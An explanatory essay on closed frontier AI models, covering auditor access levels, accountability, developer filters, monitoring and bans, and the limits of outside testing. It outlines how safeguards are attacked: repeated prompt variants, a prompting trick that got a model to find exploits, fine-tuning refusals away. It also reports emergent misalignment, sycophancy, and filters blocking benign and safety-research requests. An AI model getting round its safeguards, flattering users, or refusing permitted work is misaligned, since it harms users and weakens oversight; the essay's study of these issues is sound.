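# Closed frontier AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5: what developers control and what outsiders can check

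## What a closed model is and who can see what

A closed AI model is one that its developer keeps on its own computers and offers to other people only as a service. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app, sends text to a data centre and gets only text back. Keeping the model on its own computers lets the developer watch how people use it, block some uses and withdraw it altogether. It also means that outsiders know little about the model beyond what they can learn by prompting it and what the developer chooses to tell them.

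The most important thing the developer keeps private is the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic using the weights, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds of training reward some kinds of answers over others, which is how a developer gets a model to follow instructions or refuse a request for help with a weapon.

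Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without permission, record what happens inside it as it runs, and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, can undo refusals that the developer trained in. But nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights the way a programmer reads source code.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. OpenAI released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025, days before GPT-5. "Open-weight" refers only to the weights, so the developer can still keep the training data secret. Once people have downloaded a copy, the developer cannot take it back or see what they do with it. Outside software can use a closed model only through an API, a programming interface that accepts a request, runs the model on the developer's machines and returns the reply.

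### What a user of GPT-5 reaches

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is a system of several models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying report on tests and safeguards, a fast model answers most questions and a slower "thinking" model takes the harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and cues such as a request to think hard. OpenAI keeps retraining the router on signals such as users switching models. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI opened the system to all users, with more usage for Plus subscribers and a version with extended reasoning for Pro subscribers. So two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may get answers from different models, and a test run in the app one month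 may not give the same result the next.

OpenAI runs additional software around the thinking models. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a second monitor, which checks whether a reply contains dangerous help before the user sees it. OpenAI also scans conversations for attempts to create a biological threat, bans the accounts responsible and, in extreme cases, may notify the police. Companies that build products on the API can tag each of their users with an identifier, so that OpenAI can cut off one person without cutting off the rest. Vetted life-science customers can apply for a less restricted version. These controls work because every request passes through OpenAI's computers, but this arrangement also makes the model harder to study. An outsider who gets no answer often cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the reply. *Black-Box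 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem with testing from outside, because the tester cannot examine the filters and the model separately.

The thinking model writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before it answers, but users cannot read it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, they can get a summary, for which some must first verify their organisation, or an encrypted copy that their software can send back with the next request but cannot read. They still pay for the hidden reasoning, which made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in the guide's sample reply. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for hiding it but does not elaborate. For the open-weight models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*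 asks companies that host them to return the raw reasoning by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Developers, unlike ChatGPT users, can request the fixed version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 and run the same test on it months later. (They can also request "chat-latest", which OpenAI repoints at newer models as ChatGPT changes.) OpenAI has scheduled the dated version and any fine-tuned versions of it to shut down on 11 December 2026, with six months' notice. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that, but others will no longer be able to check published findings about GPT-5 by testing it. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss, by contrast, will keep working as long as somebody has hardware to run it.

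OpenAI published a good deal about GPT-5's test results and much less about how it made the model. The system card describes the training data in one sentence, as public internet data, information obtained through partnerships, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Its section on data and training does not name any dataset or give the number of weights or the amount of computing power. OpenAI released a summary of its report on biological safeguards but kept the full version internal, since some of the detail could help attackers. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a description of a filter, but it less clearly applies to information such as the list of data sources.

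GPT-5 is now well behind OpenAI's best models. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, from the news site 9to5Mac, lists the models that followed it, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra to late October. The newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, recorded both in the API on 17 November. OpenAI also sells specialised models, such as GPT-6 Cyber for security work and GPT-6 Rosalind for biology, only to organisations it has approved.

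### Levels of access

What outsiders can learn about these models depends on their access. Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" and "de facto white-box". With de facto white-box access, a tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. The table pairs each of the four main levels of access with a safety question that outsiders can investigate at that level.

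| Level | What the investigator can reach | A question that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Does the service give usable help with a weapon when someone disguises the request? |
| Grey-box | Some internal values too, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token | When the model refused, how close did it come to complying? |
| White-box | All the weights and internal activity, with freedom to alter the model | Does a dangerous ability that the model never displays come back after fine-tuning? |
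| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results, staff | Did training reward the model for hiding its reasoning? |

The first three levels nest, so that white-box access includes everything in grey-box access, and grey-box everything in black-box. Outside-the-box access is separate, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. A person could hold the weights and know nothing about the training data, or the other way round. (For the black-box row, the level below is having no access at all and reading what the developer publishes.)

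Grey-box access can help a tester estimate the risk of harmful answers that are too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request once in 100,000 tries. A tester with black-box access who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of seeing only refusals. A tester who can read the token probabilities can take the opening words of a compliant answer and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn, which gives the likelihood of that opening without having to wait for it to appear. This covers only one wording, so the true risk may be higher.

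White-box access lets a tester search in a more directed way. The tester can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the chance of a given output, and use them to find inputs that nobody would have thought to type. The tester can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them.

The last row is included because a model's weights don't record what its training rewarded. METR, a research nonprofit that tested GPT-5 before release, had to ask OpenAI about this, and OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

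Sources disagree on the labels in the table. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" differently, to mean the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a business has when it runs somebody else's model. Readers therefore learn very little from an evaluator's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what the evaluator could access.

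### Who normally has which level

The public has the weakest form of black-box access, through a routed service that changes without notice. Paying developers also have black-box access, but they can test a fixed version and have some control over how long the model reasons. Two features that gave some developers slightly more access are being phased out. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which let customers adjust a model on the company's machines without holding the weights. Organisations that had never used it lost the option in May 2026, and the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

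Academic researchers mostly use the same API as any other customer. This is less access than the field is used to, since most academic work on evaluating AI developed around models whose weights, data and methods were open, as Casper and colleagues note. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes practical problems with this access, including safeguards that can mask a model's capabilities and rate limits that can leave a tester with too few samples for a reliable result.

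Evaluators under contract get more access. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, selected internal results, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the raw chain of thought. Some experts used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements. This is generous black-box access with some outside-the-box access, but OpenAI's description mentions neither weights nor activations (the values inside the network as it runs). Testers get the extra access only when OpenAI judges that a particular test needs it.

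OpenAI says it works with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but the same post does not describe what access either has. An official who investigates an accident without a prior arrangement may have no more access than a customer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more access.

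A developer's employees are the only people who normally have both white-box and outside-the-box access, though access varies even among them. OpenAI keeps extra security controls around helpful-only versions of GPT-5 to guard against theft.

### What accountability requires

More access does not by itself make a developer accountable to anybody. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 political science paper on the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Later scholarship, including *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, still divides the relationship this way.

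Bovens is fairly flexible about the form each part takes. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as in his example of voluntary audits. The consequences can be as soft as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. Both points matter for AI, where much outside testing depends on the developer's consent and evaluators cannot fine anyone. A voluntary test could count as accountability on this definition, provided that the developer is not free to offer whatever account it likes and can face consequences for a bad result.

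Publication alone does not amount to accountability. It gives a forum material to work with but does not ensure that any particular body examines it. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", though he acknowledges that some scholars would settle for reporting and debate. A system card addressed to the general public is information in this sense. Whether it becomes part of an account depends on who can question the developer about it and what happens if the answers are poor.

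The level of access mainly affects the middle part, the ability to judge. An evaluator who can only send prompts to GPT-5 can detect false statements by OpenAI about how the service behaves, but has almost no way to test statements about the training data's contents.

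## The developers' case for keeping models closed

Developers defend closed models mainly by arguing that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a new model, but a developer that hosts the model can respond to what it learns after release. OpenAI (2020) made this argument when it launched its first API, saying "it feels inherently safer" to offer models as a service than to publish them with no way to adjust access later.

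A newer, stronger version of the argument is that closure lets a developer release a model it would otherwise hold back. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for its new Mythos model and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public with new filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Those filters run on computers that Anthropic controls or has contracts for. They would do little on a model that people could download and alter, so in a case like this a developer that couldn't keep its model closed might not release it at all.

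### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, for phishing or disinformation. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, to give others time to look for problems. After seeing no significant misuse, it published the full weights. OpenAI (2024) described this history in a submission to a US government inquiry on open weights. In 2020 it released the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead and reviewed each customer's application before letting it go live.

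Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, developed a general theory of this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). He starts from the fact that a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. An owner of ordinary facts can share some and withhold others, but Shevlane thinks this fails for "how to" information because no amount of it allows the good uses while ruling out the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users either couldn't generate replies or found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot.

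Shevlane proposes letting people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model file. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. He prefers models that run in the cloud because a filter is of little use if the user can delete it.

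OpenAI went further with GPT-4 in 2023. Citing competition and safety, it left the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the training data and the training method out of its technical report. Structured access does not require withholding all of this. Shevlane warns against equating it with a lack of transparency, since some facts about a model are very valuable to the public but of little use to someone who wants to copy it.

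### Why nobody can undo a release of weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's involvement and pass the file on. A developer can prohibit some uses in a licence, but to enforce the licence it would have to find out who was breaking its terms.

Because a developer cannot take back weights once they are published, one that is unsure how dangerous a model is can keep its options open by holding the weights and deciding later. Shevlane adds that the danger can change after release, for instance when somebody invents a technology that makes an old model more useful to an attacker.

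This is an argument for delaying release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 before eventually releasing it. OpenAI accepts in its 2024 submission that today's frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely". On that view, keeping models closed gives people time to develop defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. How much time they have depends on how soon others publish a comparable model.

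### What hosting lets a developer do

A developer can train any model to refuse dangerous requests. Hosting the model adds a second barrier, because the developer can run classifiers alongside it, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that requests that narrowly get past them tend to be harmless too. When the classifiers flag a question to Fable, a weaker Claude model answers it. At launch in June 2026 this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would at first block some benign requests.

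Filters work better when the developer also monitors use over time. One known attack sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A reviewer who sees the whole series can easily spot the attack. Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives this reason for keeping prompts and replies for 30 days, including those of business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Staff can read a conversation only if the system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Customers still lose some privacy, and Anthropic has since been working on a version that monitors data inside the customer's own storage.

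Monitoring also helps the developer identify accounts to ban. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators had used their accounts to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under false names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI could therefore learn about the operation from these reports, which it could not have done if the operators had been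 running a downloaded model.

People can get around bans, though. OpenAI already blocked access from Russia, and these operators got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one actor that used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. A ban slows such people down and exposes their methods, but it doesn't stop them from using AI.

A developer can also give different people different versions. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious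 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first.

The developer can loosen or tighten restrictions from one version to the next. Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, according to its September *System Card* (2026). Three months earlier, a trick that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities had led the US government to intervene.

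That intervention also showed how completely a developer can withdraw a closed model. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it was removing both models for everyone. An order like this could not have recalled a model from people who had already downloaded it.

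### A flaw discovered a month after release

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. On 1 April a security researcher reports that a certain way of wording requests gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software.

If the model is closed, the developer can act within hours. It can block the wording with a crude filter, send all security questions to an older model, or switch the new one off. It can also search stored conversations for the trick, ban the accounts that used it and warn the hospitals, although with 30-day retention it would just have deleted the conversations from launch day. Meanwhile, it can train a better classifier and apply it to every user at once, including attackers, who cannot opt out. It cannot retrieve attack code that the model has already written, and somebody may soon find another wording that works.

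If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask the companies that host the model to switch, and careful users will. An attacker will keep the March version, and the developer has no logs from private copies to check whether anyone has used the trick. But the trick matters less, because a capable attacker didn't need it and could have fine-tuned the refusals away on 1 March. The serious mistake was to publish a model that could write the attacks at all, and the developer needed to catch that before release. OpenAI argues much the same in its 2024 submission. It says that tests of an open-weight model should include versions that an attacker has modified, and that if the risk is still severe, the remaining remedy may be to strengthen defences elsewhere, which here means getting the hospitals to fix their software.

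The closed half of the example resembles what happened with Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored the model on 1 July. The repair made false alarms more common in ordinary coding work. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can repair a closed model for everyone within weeks, but not that this repair prevented any harm.

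### Keeping a model's discoveries secret

Most recently, developers have withheld details of findings made with their models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards.

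Anthropic does not keep all such work secret. In July it had published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened form of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing these attacks while keeping other work secret fits a long-standing practice in computer security, in which researchers do not disclose a flaw until defenders have had time to fix it.

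This is probably the clearest safety case for closure so far. If the companies had published the weights of these models, anybody with enough computing power could have used them on the same problem. Still, two companies reached such findings separately, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI both note that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and they say early discovery gives defenders time to act.

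### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Developers have never claimed that safety is their only motive. When OpenAI explained in 2020 why it had chosen to offer an API, it listed revenue first. Its other two reasons were that large models are too expensive for smaller firms to run and that an API lets OpenAI respond to misuse. The expense is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since a developer can offer an API and also release the weights. Revenue does explain withholding them, because if anyone could download GPT-5, rival companies could sell access to it without having paid to train it.

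Competition best explains the secrecy about how developers build their models. Soon after GPT-4's release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an interview reproduced on downes.ca that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models grew more powerful. Safety is a real reason to hide a training method that would help a careless developer build something equally dangerous, but it applies less clearly to the number of weights in GPT-5.

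One rough test of whether a practice is only about revenue is whether it costs the developer money. Wide filters annoy paying customers, bans and vetting turn business away, and Anthropic describes its 30-day retention rule as carrying "real costs for us with customers". Revenue alone poorly explains these practices, although a company may also want to avoid a scandal or please a government. Keeping a model's size secret costs almost nothing and may hold up a rival. Hiding the chain of thought is a mixed case because OpenAI cites safety, but the raw text would also help competitors train imitations.

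Commercial pressure can also push towards openness. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source (Tech Brew, 2025), and OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are now preparing to sell shares to the public. They have to persuade investors that sales are growing quickly and governments that the models are safe, and releasing models widely with filters helps them do both.

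### Who decides who gets powerful capabilities

At present, developers largely decide who gets the upper tier of access to their models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiers but objects to the lack of accountability. It asks who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for people who are denied access. Companies set their terms ad hoc, and some security researchers complain that they do not understand what kind of access they have been given. Developers also have a conflict of interest, since being a trusted partner of the US government may be worth money to them.

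Developers and their defenders have two main replies. The first is that closed models reach a great many people. OpenAI points to its free and cheap services, and a Fable user gets most of what the model can do. The second is that a company can operate the controls without setting the rules itself. Shevlane suggests that governments could regulate access decisions, or companies could hand them to outside bodies. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

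The second reply is better, but the arrangement it describes did not exist in June 2026. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A RUSI publication concluded that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. Closure made this possible, because a government that can give orders to one company can control access for all its users. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved this on 26 June, and users elsewhere had no formal say in either decision.

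## The critics' case: what outsiders cannot check

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, but users have no comparable view of what the developer does. Critics say outsiders often cannot confirm a company's claims about its model or repeat their own earlier tests. Outside testing is still worthwhile, and outside testers have supplied some of the best evidence for these complaints.

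### What outside testing has found

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. They had another AI model play a troubled user in conversations about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. They tested each version of ChatGPT in 14 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 scored about a third as high as the older GPT-4o on a combined measure of flattery, escalation, harmful advice and treating delusions as true, but it still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held with every grader. The researchers needed none of OpenAI's internal data to confirm the improvement or find the remaining problems.

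Outsiders have also made discoveries by fine-tuning closed models through an API. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recounts a well-known result by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it began to give disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humanity. One of the models they used was GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI is closing that service, so newcomers can no longer try the same experiment on its closed models.

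Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Such access gives auditors direct evidence of what a system does, lets them reuse the same test on systems built in different ways, and does not require the company to reveal trade secrets. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box testing cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The auditor must also be able to access the system, and the system must stay the same long enough to be studied.

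### The service can change without notice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT. Some people had used those models as therapists and friends, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described their protests as a crisis of trust for the company. The router that chose between the GPT-5 models also failed for part of the first day. Sam Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to let paying users keep GPT-4o and to make it clearer which model was answering. Anyone who evaluated ChatGPT on launch day therefore tested a different mix of models from the one people used afterwards.

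Less visible changes can matter as much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated an earlier benchmark, which had tested GPT-5 through the API in August, using the same prompts in October. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar margin. The researchers had used the API name that follows ChatGPT's updates, not a dated version, but anyone who still relied on the August result in October would have been badly wrong about the model behind that name.

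The concern goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The March version had usually worked through the problem step by step, while the June version mostly just answered that the number was not prime, which was correct for half the numbers. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76% over the same period. The study suggests that an ordinary update can make a model much worse at a task without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence of secret changes, though it is often cited as such, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates and both were available when the researchers tested them.

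Developers reply that researchers who need a stable model can request a dated version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this reply. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests, they compared the average over 24 readings with the average over the next 24. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across the 189 endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes, but none on OpenAI's 19. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. Publishing the weights evidently does not make a hosted service stable, although someone who downloads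 a copy can avoid the problem.

Dated versions help a good deal, at least at OpenAI, but not for studying ChatGPT as most people use it, because the app has filters, hidden instructions and routing that the API may lack. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, even though OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. The difference between the app and the API was much smaller for GPT-5. They also point out that nobody outside OpenAI can test the router at scale, because outsiders can't send it large numbers of conversations automatically.

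A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same, if the company changes the software around it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, and blames the bugs alone. In spring 2026, it made three changes that degraded Claude Code, its programming tool. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the code worse. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected. Anthropic had told users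 about the lower default, but the other two problems were uncovered only after weeks of complaints. Researchers who tested only the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether an API serves the model it is supposed to. The tester sends about 25 prompts to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and counts how many characters match, position by position, in each pair of replies to the same prompt. The score is the average match among the API's replies, plus the average match among the trusted copy's replies, minus twice the average match between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the score should be close to zero. To find out whether a higher score could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates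 the score.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and reports that the replies one of them sold as GPT-5 did not match those from the official service.

Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners has a trusted copy of GPT-5. An outsider can save replies from the official API and compare them with later ones, which may reveal a change, but this cannot show that the model that gave the first replies was the one OpenAI had tested for its system card. Changes are also becoming harder to detect in some new models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, no longer returns the token probabilities that made hourly monitoring cheap. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because researchers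 have used them to work out parts of a closed model's design.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute, which is to find prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely next token. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, while even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. The method costs little and needs only the text of the replies, but it cannot show what changed or why.

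### Researchers need the developer's permission

A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help somebody build a weapon has to ask it for that help. The request may be identical to a criminal's, and the developer's monitoring system may suspend the account. The researcher then loses the access needed to finish the study and, if the request broke the terms of use, may also worry about being sued.

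In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a 2024 report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that few had an adequate process for appealing against a suspension. Some developers promised not to take action against people who reported vulnerabilities in the approved way, but Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that these promises were strong enough to stop legal risk from deterring researchers. Some offered researchers free or cheaper API access but chose who received it, so they could favour projects that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

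*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by a group led by Shayne Longpre, proposes a remedy in which developers would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because anyone caught misusing a model can claim to be a researcher. The company whose product is being tested should not be the only one to decide who is telling the truth. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a fast appeals process for researchers and, in the longer term, an access programme run by an independent body.

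Developers have since put more effort into programmes for approved users. Outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions on security work. These programmes are useful to the organisations that get in, but a safe harbour would also protect researchers whom the company had never heard of or did not like.

They also cover only some subjects. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from June 2026, one participant could not recall an equivalent programme for research on AI itself. Others complained that filters hindered safety work. One said cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Another, who works on long-term strategy at the research group Forethought, reported that Fable had blocked requests reasonably often over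 about five days of use, although the work mostly involved reviewing documents. Access also varied between evaluators. For testing before release, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, while Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. These are informal comments from people who were trying to do the work.

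Developers can fairly reply that they have to vet people before removing safeguards, since the text of a request does not reveal who sent it. This is a good reason to refuse an unknown researcher a version without filters, but a weaker one to refuse a safe harbour for testing the ordinary product. A researcher who tries to get past the filters on the public version of ChatGPT has no capability that other customers lack, and if the attempt succeeds, OpenAI learns about a flaw that an attacker could also have found. Bans would deter attackers less if some of them could pass as researchers, but independent review of disputed cases would limit this problem.

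Even a researcher with a secure account cannot see how other people use the service. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers shared any information about usage trends. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published usage reports, including an OpenAI study that found 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Kirgis and colleagues note that independent evaluators have to take such reports at face value because they do not have the conversations to check them against.

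### Employees get the best models first

Companies use some of the most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them. *Model access for third-parties* uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what employees can use and what is available to outside safety researchers and auditors. It considers several causes. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after its own staff start using it. It may add filters for outsiders that do not apply to employees. Outsiders may also be unable to afford to run the model at the scale employees do, or to fine-tune it for their own work.

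When the post appeared, Fable 5 was suspended and the public could not buy the most powerful models. Fable 5 has since returned, but the companies still have models they have not released. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December came from tests of such models, and no outsider could have checked beforehand whether those models could find them.

The author expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that the same delay will matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of a company's researchers every three months. Outsiders who are three months behind will then always be half as productive. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, outsiders with the same delay will fall further behind.

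The post illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In June 2028, insiders' software research would go 2.8 times as fast as it would without AI, against roughly twice as fast for outsiders who are three months behind. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 9, and by May 2029 they would be 1,700 and 84. The insiders' advantage would grow from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold in less than a year, even though the delay would stay at three months. The forecast is speculative, and the author thinks it overstates the gap because most outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The general argument depends only on progress continuing to accelerate. If it does, evaluators will be examining systems with older tools than the much better ones the company used to build them.

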